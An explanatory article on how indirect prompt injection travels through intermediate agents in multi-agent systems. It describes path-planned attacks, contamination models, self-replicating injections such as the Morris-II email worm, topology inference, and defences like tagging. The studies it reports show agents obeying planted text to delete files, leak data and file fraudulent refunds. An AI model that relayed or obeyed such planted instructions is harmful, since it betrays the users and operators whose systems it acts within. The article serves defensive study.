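# Routing adversarial content through chains of intermediate agents in multi-agent systems

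## Background: agents, messages and injected instructions

A multi-agent system is a group of AI agents that work on a shared task and pass each other messages, tasks or files. Suppose one agent in a company's system can run commands on the company's servers. It accepts messages only from other agents in the system, so outsiders can't message it directly. But another agent reads web pages, which anyone can publish. If a sentence from a page ends up in that agent's notes, and a third agent copies the notes into a plan, the sentence can reach the command-running agent as part of an ordinary message. The restriction doesn't block the message because it checks only which agent sent it, not who originally wrote the text.

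### Agents and the links between them

A language model is a program that takes text and predicts how it continues. An agent here is a language model that reads inputs, keeps a working context and acts through tools. The context is the text available to the model at a given time, and the tools are functions it can call, such as a web search, a mail client or a command line. *An Empirical Study of Privacy Leakage Chains via Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a typical design, in which a controller program assembles the context from the user's prompts, the interaction history, the model's earlier tool calls and the tools' outputs, and the model receives all of it as text.

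In a multi-agent system, the agents have different roles. One may search while another writes code or checks the work. An orchestrator, which can be another agent or an ordinary program, divides up the task and decides which agent acts next. Output from one agent becomes input to another through a channel, which can be a direct message, a shared file or a shared memory store. An agent may read a file or memory entry days after another agent wrote it.

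A system's topology is the graph of which agents can pass content to which others. In a chain, each agent receives content from the one before it and passes its output to the next. In a star, a hub, usually the orchestrator, exchanges messages with every other agent, and the others have no links to each other. A tree arranges agents in levels, with the lower ones reporting to a parent. A ring is a chain whose last agent feeds the first, and in a full mesh every agent can pass content to every other. Working systems often mix these shapes. *Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes two systems for software development. MetaGPT passes work down a chain of agents, while ChatDev links its phases in a chain but has the agents within a phase debate.

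### Prompt injection, direct and indirect

Prompt injection is an attack that gets a model to follow text as an instruction when it should treat that text as data. The term dates from 2022. In the direct form, the attacker is the user, who types something that overrides the developer's instructions, perhaps to get around a content restriction or to extract the hidden instructions themselves.

In indirect prompt injection, the attacker has no access to the system but writes something that the system will later process. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's tool that asks a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it, and the model complies. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) compares the technique to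 phishing, with the AI in place of the person who opens the email. Gavish (2026) notes in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that the attack may work without direct input from the user.

Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the indirect form in *Not what you've signed up for*. Earlier work had assumed that the attacker was also the person prompting the model. Greshake and colleagues observed that once an application fetches documents for a model, anyone who can write one of those documents can write part of the prompt, and they likened processing such text to running untrusted code. They distinguished passive delivery, where the attacker places text on a website or in a code repository and waits for a system to retrieve it, from active delivery, where the attacker sends the text, for instance by email to a mailbox that a model reads.

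Their demonstrations covered Microsoft's search chatbot Bing Chat, code-completion engines and their own test applications. Bing Chat could read the page the user had open in the Edge browser, and text on the page that the user could not see still affected the model. The paper also predicted that injections could spread between applications. A model that reads and sends email could forward an injection to new recipients, and a model that writes to a shared memory could leave one there for other applications to read.

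In November 2025 OpenAI had not yet seen significant adoption of prompt injection by attackers. Google searched a public web archive, covering 2 to 3 billion pages a month, and found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026). The security firm Forcepoint found pages aimed at agents that can make payments, including one that spelled out a complete PayPal transaction. Neither company found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, though Forcepoint saw the same templates on several domains. The absolute number of malicious injections may still be small despite the 32% rise, and Google reports that most of the text its early searches flagged was harmless, much of it articles explaining prompt injection.

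### Why a model has no firm boundary between data and instructions

Older software had a similar problem and largely solved it. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Parameterised queries prevent this by fixing the command in advance and passing the user's text separately, so the database never interprets that text as a command. David C argues that language models have no equivalent place for this separation, because they process instructions and data in the same way, by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far. He expects that developers may never fully eliminate prompt injection, and recommends limiting what a misled model can do.

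Developers mark where text comes from by wrapping system instructions, user messages and tool output in different role tags, and they train models to give some roles more authority than others. According to *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026), delimiters and role labels are useful practice but "do not create a hard security boundary".

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, looked for the reason in the internal activations of several models. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in each of five role tags and trained a simple classifier to tell from the activations which tag surrounded a passage. Because the words were the same every time, the classifier could learn only the tag's effect on the activations. They then ran it on real conversations and found that the style of the text outweighed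 the tag around it. When they put user-style text inside tool tags, as happens when a web page contains a hidden command, the classifier gave it an average probability of 76 to 88% of being user text, depending on the model, and never more than 20% of being tool output.

The same measurement predicted whether an agent would follow an injected command. Ye and colleagues hid one fixed command, to send a secret file to an outside server, in web pages under 212 different framings, and asked an agent to summarise the pages. In 1,000 attempts, the agent sent the file 2% of the time where the classifier rated the command least like user text and 70% of the time where it rated the command most like user text. In another experiment, they forged text in the style of a model's own reasoning, which got harmful requests past the safety training of chat models in 61% of attempts. Rewording the forged text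 to remove that style while keeping the argument cut this to 10%. The internal measurements come from four models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, so they do not establish how models much larger than these represent roles.

Single agents have become much harder to inject. Attackers failed against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in all 129 scenarios of a browser test, and in a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan they succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for the earlier Opus 4.8, as The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reported. In September 2026 Anthropic described Claude Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model on an external benchmark of indirect injection. Before either model came out, Ye and colleagues attributed the good scores of the time to training on known attack patterns. They cited human testers who reached success rates near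 100% against models with near-perfect benchmark results. How well the newer models cope with unfamiliar forms of injection will depend largely on whether they keep track of who is speaking or have only learned many more patterns.

Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) note in *LLM agents security duality* that planners, critics and other specialised agents exchange messages that mix directives with evidence. The receiving agent has to act on part of each message and only note the rest.

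Even a perfect separation of data from instructions would not prevent every attack. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that false data can do damage without containing any instructions, for example when an agent uses it to fill in the arguments of a tool call. If a page gives the wrong download address for a program, an agent that installs software may use that address. "Injected content" therefore covers any text or images that an attacker plants so that an agent will treat them as instructions or as trusted facts.

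### What the attacker can and cannot do

In this threat model (the powers the attacker is assumed to have), the attacker controls some material outside the system, such as a web page, a comment under an article or an email. Anyone with a website or an email account has the access this attack requires. The attacker controls none of the agents, cannot read or change the messages between them, and cannot write directly to the target agent, the one whose behaviour the attacker wants to influence. An edge agent, meaning one that reads outside material, picks up the content, and intermediate agents pass it along, usually while doing their own tasks correctly.

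Other research assumes a more powerful attacker. Some studies start with an agent that is already malicious. He et al. instead studied interception, in which the attacker reads every message addressed to one victim agent and sends that agent instructions in response. A separate language model writes the instructions, evaluates after each exchange how well the last ones worked, and revises them. The attacker knows what task the system is working on but not the system's topology or which models it uses.

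He and colleagues tried this on small systems of agents running GPT-4o, with two software frameworks, four topologies and four sets of test problems. Success rates ranged from 40.7% to 99.3%. Attempts to make the system add a harmful function to a program succeeded at least 73.1% of the time. Changing the answer to a multiple-choice question was harder, probably because the other agents could more easily detect the change.

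These rates do not apply to an attacker who can only plant content. The interceptor writes directly to the victim and gets feedback in every round, while a planted page has to get through every agent on the way and its author may never learn what happened to it. The results for the chain are still informative about relaying, because the victim was the second of three agents and the third submitted the answer. An attack therefore succeeded only if the third agent went along with what the victim passed on, which it did in 77.4 to 99.3% of cases, depending on the task and framework.

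### A system of six agents

This section shows how planted content travels, using a hypothetical company whose six agents keep its server software up to date.

| Agent | Task | Receives from | Passes to |
|---|---|---|---|
| W, web reader | Reads software makers' pages and forums | The web | S |
| M, mail reader | Reads incoming support mail | Outside senders | S |
| S, summariser | Condenses the findings into a brief | W, M | R, P |
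| R, reviewer | Checks the brief and comments on it | S | P |
| P, planner | Decides what needs doing | S, R | E |
| E, executor | Runs commands on the servers | P | No other agent |

Only W and M read outside material, so they are the edge agents. E is the target. P is the closest to an orchestrator because it decides what E works on.

A hop is one transfer of content, and hop 1 is the edge agent's reading of the attacker's material. A sentence on a web page reaches W at hop 1, S at hop 2, P at hop 3 and E at hop 4. If it goes through the reviewer, it reaches R at hop 3, P at hop 4 and E at hop 5. Email adds two routes of the same lengths through M. All four routes include S and P, but only two include R. The reviewer can therefore approve or reject a brief that P has already received directly from S.

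The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the attacker's intended effect occurs. Suppose the attacker wants E to run a particular command and makes 200 attempts, each with a fresh page. The planted text reaches E in 30 attempts, and E runs the command in 10 of those, so the attack success rate is 10 out of 200, or 5%. The rate also depends on the goal. An attacker who only wants a false statement in the brief needs the text to reach S, two hops in.

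Attack success rates depend on the setting and the number of attempts, as Anthropic's February 2026 figures for Claude Opus 4.6, reported by VentureBeat, show. In a constrained coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking and no added safeguards, 17.8% of attacks succeeded on the first attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. With safeguards, the rate at 200 attempts was 57.1%. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the rate would reach about 79% after eight attempts (1 − (1 − 0.178)⁸). The measured rate was no higher than that after 200, which suggests that attacks succeeded early in some test scenarios and kept failing in others.

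## How an attacker reaches an agent that accepts no outside messages

In the company's system, the executor E accepts messages only from the planner P. This rule limits who can write to E directly, but E's exposure to outsiders depends on every path that leads to it. An agent is reachable from another point in the system if content can travel from that point to the agent through a series of channels of any length.

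A defender can find out who can reach E by tracing messages backwards. Only P sends to E directly, but P receives messages from the summariser S and the reviewer R, and S receives them from the web reader W and the mail reader M. All five other agents can therefore reach E. So can anyone who publishes a page that W reads, since the page's text can pass through W, S and P and arrive at E at hop 4.

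Stricter checks on the sender do not shorten this list. Suppose P signs every message cryptographically, so E knows for certain where each one came from. *MESA* (Li, Domico and colleagues, 2026) points out that authentication establishes who sent a message and that nobody altered it on the way, but not whether its content is true or whether the sender is compromised. If P copies a command from a forum post into its plan, P's signature on the plan is still genuine.

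This kind of attack needs only two agents. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) gives an example in which one agent reads text messages and another manages settings. The user asks the first agent to read out a new message, which contains a request to remove an app. The first agent forwards the request to the settings agent, which tries to uninstall the app. Anyone who can text the user can therefore reach the settings agent at hop 2.

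*Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (2026) separates the movement of content from the right to act, using three graphs that record who can deliver messages to whom, who can authorise an action and who can request it. In its reimbursement example, an agent can relay a claim that someone has approved the payment, even though the agent has no right to approve or trigger it. Similarly, W has no right to run commands on the servers. Even if the company enforces that restriction perfectly, W's text can still influence the commands, because E has the right to run them and W has a path to E.

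*SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems, stresses that the impact of an attack depends on the authority an attacker can reach as well as on the number of agents. A path from the web to an agent that formats reports, for example, is usually a minor risk. An assessor with limited time can start with the agents that have dangerous tools and trace the paths back from them.

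### Links that nobody drew

Tracing paths only works if the graph is complete, and design diagrams often leave channels out. If R saves its comments in a folder that E also reads, the folder is a link from R to E, and outside text can reach E without going through P.

Some products connect agents to one another by default. Aaron Costello of the security firm AppOmni examined Now Assist, the AI agent product of the business software company ServiceNow. Its agents can call on one another when one cannot finish a task alone. The product automatically puts agents deployed to the same chat channel in one team and marks each as discoverable by the others, often without users knowing.

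Costello set up two of the product's standard agents. One read and categorised support tickets, and the other could read and change records. He created an ordinary user who could file tickets but not read other people's, and planted instructions in a ticket from that user. When an administrator asked the first agent to categorise the ticket, it brought in the second, which copied the contents of a restricted ticket into the attacker's ticket. The agents ran with the administrator's privileges, and ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. In other tests, Costello got the agents to give a malicious user the administrator role and to send data out by email.

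ServiceNow confirmed that the agents had behaved as designed and clarified its documentation. The ticket's author did not need to know that the second agent existed, because the product's orchestrator looks for a suitable agent whenever a task needs one.

The graph can also change while a system runs. Yang and colleagues note that deployed systems may create new agents, reroute messages and delegate authority during a task, whereas most security tests keep all of this fixed. A list of paths to E made at design time may therefore miss paths that appear later.

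### An attack planned for the whole path

Even when a path to the target agent exists, intermediate agents may drop or rewrite the content before it arrives. *Tipping the Dominos* (Liang, Yin and colleagues, 2025; revised in 2026 as *Don't Trust Your Upstream*) measured how often an attack gets through the whole chain.

Two existing attacks were built for single agents. One wears down a model's refusals over several turns of conversation, and the other shows deceptive pop-ups to an agent that operates a computer. The attacks succeeded in 36.7 to 76.7% of attempts against single agents running three different models, but in 0% of attempts against the multi-agent frameworks Magentic-One, LangManus and OWL.

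This contrast makes the frameworks look safer than they were, because the two halves of the test had different goals. A single agent failed if it clicked on a pop-up or gave a wrong answer, whereas a multi-agent system failed only if it did something harmful, such as deleting a file. In LangManus, the pop-up did put instructions into the browsing agent, but they never reached an agent that could delete anything.

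Liang and colleagues then designed content for the whole path. Their attacker, like the one in the company example, can only plant material outside the system, but does know the topology. The method picks a path from an edge agent to the target and shapes the content to resemble, at each stage, the work the next agent normally receives. In LangManus, the planted instruction went from the browsing agent to a supervisor, a planner and finally a file manager, which deleted the file.

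The main experiment covered the three frameworks, five topologies and three models. The planted instructions were either for an unrelated action, such as visiting an irrelevant web page, or for a harmful one, such as running a destructive command. There were five versions of each, with ten trials per version. Success rates for the different combinations ranged from 40 to 78%.

In a separate test, the edge agents passed the instruction on in 56 to 94% of trials, or about 76% on average. Complete attacks succeeded about 58% of the time on average, so out of 100 attempts, roughly 24 failed at the first agent and another 18 somewhere after it.

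The success rate depended mostly on the model and hardly at all on the framework. Complete attacks succeeded in about 66% of trials with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 57% with DeepSeek-R1 and 50% with GPT-4o. The versions tested date from November 2024 to May 2025, and newer models are far harder to inject when they work alone. A system built from newer models would probably show much lower rates, particularly at hop 1, but it would have the same attack paths because these depend on how the agents are connected.

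Other measurements vary widely. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) reports success rates of 31% for injection between agents in a six-agent test system and 28% for cascading injection, in which one compromised agent causes the whole system to fail. *ATLAS*, a 2026 attack study presented at the machine learning conference ICML, reports an 85.9% success rate on 25 objectives across four business scenarios and four models. The ATLAS attacker can query the system repeatedly and try another route when an agent agrees to a request but does not carry it out. An attacker who plants a web page and waits can do neither, so the lower figures apply better to that case.

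### A model of how contamination spreads

To choose a path, Liang and colleagues use a simple model of contamination in the graph. Each agent i has a contamination level Tᵢ between 0 (clean) and 1 (fully contaminated). The entry agent starts at 1 and all the others at 0. Time then moves in steps, and at each step an agent takes in an amount Iᵢ from the agents that pass content to it:

Iᵢ(t) = [average of Tⱼ(t − 1) over all agents j that pass content to i]ᵖ

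The exponent p is usually greater than 1, which makes weak contamination count for less. With p = 1.4, an average of 0.5 becomes 0.38 and an average of 0.1 becomes 0.04. The agent's own level then rises by the intake, scaled by how clean the agent still is:

Tᵢ(t) = min{1, Tᵢ(t − 1) + [1 − Tᵢ(t − 1)] × Iᵢ(t)}

Suppose that W has read the attacker's page and M is clean. S receives content from both, so the average is (1 + 0) / 2 = 0.5. With p = 1.4, S takes in 0.5 to the power 1.4, or about 0.38. S was clean before, so its new level is 0 + (1 − 0) × 0.38 = 0.38. Repeating the calculation for every agent gives these levels:

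| Step | W | M | S | R | P | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.38 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.38 | 0.04 |

Contamination first reaches E at step 3, which is hop 4 because W's reading of the page is hop 1. Liang and colleagues stop the calculation when no new agent becomes contaminated, and the levels at that point are useful for comparing agents. E's level of 0.04 is not a 4% chance that the attack succeeds. An agent in this model can never become cleaner, so if the steps continued, every agent downstream of W would approach 1.

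The averaging is a strong assumption because it treats a clean mail reader as protection against a contaminated web reader. This is reasonable if S compares the two and notices a conflict, but wrong if S copies the most relevant sentence from each. If the company switched M off, S would have only one source and its level would rise to 1 at the first step. In a chain, every agent has a single source, so nothing dilutes the contamination and the model gives every agent a level of 1, however long the chain is.

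To test the model, Liang and colleagues used flooding, in which contaminated agents pass the content to as many others as they can. They scored how closely each agent's output matched the meaning of the original instruction, with 1 for an identical meaning. In a chain of seven agents, the measured score fell from 0.98 at the first agent to 0.90 at the last, while the model predicted 1 for every agent. In the star, with p = 1.4, the model predicted 0.62 for the fifth agent and 0.08 for the seventh, and the measured scores were 0.49 and 0.22.

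The model was thus roughly right about which agents the content would affect most. In the star and tree networks, its estimates tended to be too high near the entry point and too low for some agents further away. The low estimates matter to defenders too, because the same team's defence, T-Guard, uses the model to decide which agents to trust.

A path's total strength is the sum of its agents' levels, with a discount for distance:

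Strength of a path = Σ δ^(dᵢ) × Tᵢ, over all agents i on the path

Here dᵢ is the number of transfers between the entry agent and agent i, and δ is between 0 and 1. If δ is 0.9, an agent three transfers away counts for 0.9³, or 73%, of its level. With the levels from step 3, the direct path through W, S, P and E has a strength of about 2.0, and the path that also includes R has a strength of about 2.5.

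The longer path gets the higher score because the formula adds the strengths, so another contaminated agent always raises the total. The formula has no term for the chance that R reads the brief and rejects it. It therefore fits a reviewer who approves whatever arrives, and whose approval might even make P more confident, but it poorly fits one who catches mistakes.

### How much the choice of path matters

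Liang and colleagues repeated the main experiment with a random path instead of the planned one. The average success rate fell from 61% to 19% for unrelated actions and from 54% to 6% for harmful ones.

The results for the chain suggest that the path formula does not account for this whole difference. A chain has only one path from the entry agent to the target, so the formula has no choice to improve, yet success still fell from about 54% to 12% with random paths. Those paths probably included transfers that the system did not allow, which would make the content useless wherever it arrived. If so, the experiment mostly shows that knowing the topology helps an attacker.

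The revised version comes closer to isolating the formula's effect because it compares the planned path with both flooding and the shortest path. In the mesh, the planned path was longer than the shortest path but succeeded more often, so counting hops is a poor way to find the most dangerous path. A company that checks only the shortest path to its executor may leave open a path that is more likely to succeed.

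### Differences between topologies

The planned attack worked best in the star and the tree. These are averages over the three frameworks and three models:

| Topology | Unrelated action | Harmful action |
|---|---|---|
| Star | 67% | 61% |
| Tree | 65% | 57% |
| Ring | 61% | 53% |
| Chain | 59% | 49% |
| Mesh | 55% | 48% |

Liang and colleagues attribute the high rates in the star and the tree to their hubs, which pass content quickly to many agents. Distance could also explain part of the gap. In the layouts they describe, the star's entry agent is two transfers from the target and the chain's is six. The experiment changed shape and distance together, so it cannot separate their effects. The chain's rate was only about 10 percentage points lower than the star's, despite the four extra transfers.

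Li and colleagues found a much wider gap between the chain and the mesh than Liang and colleagues did. They corrupted messages on one channel at a time and counted an attack as successful if the system's final answer became wrong. On a customer service task, attacks succeeded about 35% of the time in a chain and 10% in a mesh. An agent in a mesh hears from several others and can notice when one message disagrees with the rest. The mesh may have given less protection in Liang and colleagues' study because their adversarial content usually asked for an extra action, which the other agents' messages would not normally contradict.

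*Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (2026) compared star, chain and mesh topologies whose agents had identical roles. In one scenario, the mesh produced fewer harmful outcomes than a single agent, whose rate was 10.0%. The mesh refused 78.0% of the requests at the planning stage. On OS-Harm, a safety test for agents that operate computers, the single agent's rate was 4.5%, lower than the star's 9.1%, the mesh's 13.6% and the chain's 15.9%. Because the mesh's advantage depended on the task, a company can't pick a safe topology from average results.

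In Li and colleagues' experiments, the top 20% of a system's channels accounted, on average, for more than half of the successful attacks. They distinguish a channel's exposure, meaning whether a particular attacker can get content into it, from its criticality, meaning how much harm follows if the attacker does. In the company's system, the channel from W to S is highly exposed because strangers write what W reads. It lies on a path from outside to the channel from P to E, which is critical because E acts on whatever comes through it.

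### Two working applications

Liang and colleagues also attacked two existing open-source applications. TradingAgents uses a team of agents to analyse a stock, debate it and recommend whether to buy, sell or hold. GPT Researcher searches the web and writes reports. The attacks succeeded in eight of ten scenarios on TradingAgents and nine of ten on GPT Researcher.

In one TradingAgents scenario, planted text in financial news influenced both sides of the debate, so the agents agreed on the attacker's conclusion. In another, the system stored a contaminated report in memory and recalled it later while analysing an unrelated stock. In GPT Researcher, contaminated text passed through the reviewing and publishing agents into the finished report.

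The 85% figure is the share of scenarios in which the researchers achieved the intended effect within a fixed budget of attempts, not the share of planted pages that would work. Each success took three to six rounds of revising the content. Both applications are open source, so an attacker could do the same revision on a private copy, but they would have no copy of a company's internal system to practise on.

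In two of the three failures, one in each application, the system saved contaminated output that could cause harm only if someone later brought it back in by hand. Nothing in the running system read that output again, so the graph had no link from the stored file to an agent. A similar GPT Researcher scenario succeeded because the application itself reused the contaminated report to answer follow-up questions.

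The third failure, in TradingAgents, involved a channel that did reach the agents. It carries technical indicators, which are mostly numbers calculated from market data, so it leaves little room for an instruction. False numbers might still mislead the agents, but an attacker would need control over the data behind the indicators. An attack therefore requires a channel that both reaches the agent and can carry what the attacker wants to send. A company can use both requirements to decide which links to cut or narrow.

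### Hiding the topology

Liang and colleagues' attacker knows the topology, so keeping it secret offers some protection, though less against an attacker who can publish many pages. Their random-path experiment gives a rough estimate of the benefit. Harmful attacks still succeeded 6% of the time with the wrong path, and at that rate a dozen independent attempts would have about a 52% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.94¹²).

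It is also hard to keep a system's layout secret. Many systems use open-source frameworks whose usual layouts are public, and agents may reveal their instructions when questioned. In the revised version of their study, Liang and colleagues tested whether an attacker could infer a hidden topology, and they report a reconstruction score of 0.941.

*When an Attacker Meets a Group of Agents* reports tests of a sample application on Amazon Bedrock, a service for building agents. Unit 42, the threat research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, ran the tests. The application had three specialised agents and a supervisor, which had instructions not to disclose information about the others. The testers, acting as ordinary users of the chatbot, still worked out what each agent did and then got one to file a fraudulent refund request. Bedrock's built-in guardrail against prompt attacks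 was off during these tests, and it stopped all of the attacks once the testers turned it on.

*WebWeaver* (2026) shows that an attacker who controls any single agent in the system can infer the topology from the content of the conversations that agent receives. Earlier methods asked agents for their identities, which a simple keyword filter can block.

Some researchers have tried to make the graph harder to infer. *Concealing LLM-Based Multi-Agent Topology via Phantom Structure Injection* (2026) shows observers signs of a false topology while the agents keep using the real one. In its tests, this made inference substantially less accurate and largely preserved the agents' performance. *Illusion* (2026) proposes another way to disguise the topology and notes that the earlier defence assumes the defender can rewrite the transcript the attacker sees. *Illusion* itself assumes the attacker has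 already obtained the messages between agents.

Most of these attackers have more access than someone who can only plant a web page. The Unit 42 testers could chat with the system, WebWeaver's attacker controls an agent, and *Illusion*'s attacker reads internal messages. An outsider without such access would find a custom-built system harder to map, and hiding the topology would add some difficulty. Hiding it would not help in a case like ServiceNow's, where the system itself found the agent that could carry out the planted request.

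In *MESA*, Li and colleagues make the safer assumption that the attacker knows the topology, the agents' roles and the kinds of task they perform. A company that plans on the same assumption loses little if its topology turns out to be secret. If it relies on secrecy instead and the topology leaks, every path to its executor is still open and the attacker knows which one to use.

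## How intermediate agents pass content on

In the company's system, a sentence from a forum post reaches the executor E only if the web reader W, the summariser S and the planner P each pass it on. S's context holds its own instructions, W's notes, M's notes and perhaps some earlier briefs. S uses part of this to write the brief, which R and P read. Planted text can be lost if W's notes are too long to fit into S's context, if S judges the text irrelevant or rewords it until it no longer does what the attacker wanted, or if the brief goes to an agent that has no use for it.

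Text gets past these points in three ways. The software around the agents may copy it automatically, an agent may follow an instruction in the text to copy it, or the system may store it and retrieve it later. A company needs to know which of these it faces, because telling S to ignore commands in web text may stop S from obeying a command to repeat something, but it has no effect on software that attaches W's full notes to every brief.

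A filter at the edge of the system also covers only some injection channels. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* points out that messages between agents create channels that tool-level defences cannot observe. For example, a filter on W's browser checks the page at hop 1 but never receives S's brief.

### Copying by the surrounding software

An intermediate agent can ignore planted text and the next agent will still receive it if the software around them copies content automatically. Mail programs quote the original message under a reply, orchestrators attach the conversation so far to each new task, and search indexes take in every new document.

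*Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) compared the same attacks on chains of agents with two ways of passing messages. In one, every agent saw the complete message history. In the other, each agent saw only part of the history from the agents before it, so the attack failed if any agent didn't pass on the adversarial text. Success rates were about 20% lower with partial histories.

Sharing the full history also shortens the path. If the company's orchestrator attached W's notes to every later message, E would read the forum post's text at hop 2, whatever S and P had done with it. Developers share histories because agents work better when they know what has already happened, but text from the web can then reach the executor without passing through the summariser and planner.

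In *Here Comes The AI Worm*, Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024) built an email worm that relied on automatic storage and retrieval. A worm is a program, or in this case a piece of text, that spreads copies of itself from one host to the next. They named theirs Morris-II after the Morris Worm, which spread across the internet in 1988.

The worm's hosts were email assistants that use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Software saves each email in a database. When the user wants a draft, the software finds the saved emails most similar to the new subject or message and puts them in the model's context. The worm spreads in four steps:

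1. The attacker emails a user, and the user's assistant saves the message like any other.
2. The user later asks for a draft about something else, and the software retrieves the attacker's email along with several harmless ones.
3. The model follows the instructions in the attacker's email. It adds private details from the other emails to the draft and copies the instructions in as well.
4. The user sends the draft, and the recipient's assistant saves it.

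Only the third step requires a model to follow the attacker's instructions, so Morris-II combines automatic copying with instructed copying. If the model did not follow them, the text would stay out of that draft, but the email would still be in the database for the next draft.

Cohen and colleagues define the text they need by what the model does with it. Let x be the attacker's text, G the model, and a and b any harmless text around x. Then x replicates itself if

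G(a + x + b) → a′ + x + p + b′

where a′ and b′ are new harmless text and p is the result of the malicious task, such as a list of private details. Because x appears unchanged in the output, the next model receives the same instructions as the last one.

The researchers tested this on the mailboxes of 20 employees of Enron, the energy company whose emails are a standard research collection. Each mailbox held 100 real emails plus the worm. The researchers wrote the assistant themselves and ran it on Gemini 1.5 Flash. It produced 1,000 drafts for each of three tasks: replying to an email, expanding a short text and writing a new email from a subject line. With 20 emails in the context, the full sequence of retrieval, copying and data theft succeeded in about 20% of replies and expansions. It succeeded less often for emails written from a subject line, because the software retrieved the worm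 less often.

At a rate of 20%, an infected mailbox passes the worm on in about one of every five drafts. If the drafts were independent, the probability of at least one infected email would be 67% after five drafts (1 − 0.8⁵) and 89% after ten. The worm can fail to spread many times without disappearing, but a planted sentence that S leaves out of its brief is lost unless W's notes remain somewhere in the system.

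How often the software retrieved the worm depended heavily on details unrelated to the model's obedience. When the software retrieved 70% of a mailbox, it included the worm 77.1% of the time if the worm's email opened with text about the company and 19.5% if it opened with a general greeting. The rate also depended on the embedding model, which turns text into numbers so that software can compare meanings. With 60% of the mailbox retrieved, the rate was 57.1% with Google's model and 19.9% with the smallest alternative.

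Cohen and colleagues tested how well the text survived repeated copying by sending the worm through the 20 employees in 50 random orders. They placed it in the context at every step, so the test doesn't account for retrieval failures. The combined success rate for copying and data theft stayed above 90% until the 11th hop, then fell to between 40 and 80% by the 20th, depending on how many other emails were in the context. With ten emails in the context, the rate stayed around 100% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and fell to 64% for Gemini 1.5 Pro by the 20th hop.

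*Here Comes the AI Worm* (Cohen, 2025), in the version presented at the security conference CCS, describes faster spread, with each infected client compromising 20 new ones within the first one to three days. The worm changes the text of a draft but not its recipients, so it reaches only the people the user writes to, and the private details go to them instead of the attacker. In a multi-agent system, the orchestrator's routing similarly determines where copies go.

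### Copying on instruction

Lee and Tiwari's October 2024 study focused on copying within a single multi-agent system. It was an early demonstration that text planted in a document could make one agent after another repeat it. The first agent read an email, PDF or web page, and later agents planned, summarised, edited and wrote. The planted text contained instructions for each agent to abandon its own task, carry out any part of the attack that suited its tools, and pass the whole text to the next agent. The last agent left the planted text out of its output, so the user saw only the result the attacker intended.

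The same text could therefore hold separate tasks for separate agents. The data theft version used three agents, none of which could have done it alone. The document reader passed the text to an agent with database access, which added confidential records to the message, and a third agent wrote code to send them out of the system.

Lee and Tiwari tested GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo on 120 user requests, each paired with three kinds of attack: scams, malware links and manipulated content. They compared the self-copying text with a simpler version that only told the first agent to state an instruction for the second agent to read. With full message histories, the self-copying version had a 13.92% higher success rate on GPT-4o and was 209% more effective on GPT-3.5. In data theft with more than three agents, the simpler version did 8.48% better on average, probably because reproducing a long text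 made an already complicated task harder.

When agents had only partial histories, the simpler version rarely got past the second agent. The self-copying version could go further because each agent received the order to copy again. An agent that has learned to refuse orders to repeat text might still pass on content disguised as its normal work, as in Liang and colleagues' planned attack.

GPT-3.5 resisted the attacks more often than GPT-4o, but mostly because it copied the text incompletely, took no action or produced errors. It ignored the planted text in only 9% of the failed self-copying attacks, compared with 66% for GPT-4o. When GPT-4o followed the text, it copied it accurately and carried out the task. A more capable model thus passes an attack on more reliably if it obeys the planted text, so upgrading an intermediate agent helps only if its resistance improves by more than its accuracy.

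Lee and Tiwari also proposed a defence called LLM Tagging. The system puts the sending agent's name in front of each message, so that the next agent can tell it from a user's request. They tested it alone and with older defences:

| Defence | Success without tagging | Success with tagging |
|---|---|---|
| Marking: a special symbol separates user text from agent text | 76% | 0% |
| Instruction defence: the prompt says never to modify the user's instructions | Not effective alone | 3% |
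| Sandwich: the user's request surrounds the previous agent's reply | Nearly all attacks | 16% |

Tagging alone reduced the success rate by only 5%. Ye and colleagues later found that a text's style has more influence inside a model than the tag around it, which may explain the small effect. A tag, like a signature, also identifies only the last sender.

The 0% attack success rate for marking with tagging may not hold against other attacks. Marking alone had also stopped every attack at first, but the success rate rose to 76% after Lee and Tiwari changed the attack text to neutralise the marking symbol. They wrote their attacks by hand and expected that automatically generated ones could get around tagging.

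Almost two years later, OpenAI found instructed copying in much newer models. According to *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026), OpenAI's post "Self-replicating prompt injections exist", published on 25 September 2026, describes injections that make an agent carry out the attacker's task and copy the injection into an output that others can read. GPT-Red is a model that sends attacks to OpenAI's other models, observes the responses and tries again. OpenAI uses it to make those models more robust.

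CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026) explains that OpenAI had added self-copying as a goal for GPT-Red, the attacking model, and found the injections in June while training GPT-5.6 against attacks. The test environments emphasised tasks that use connectors, such as email and calendars.

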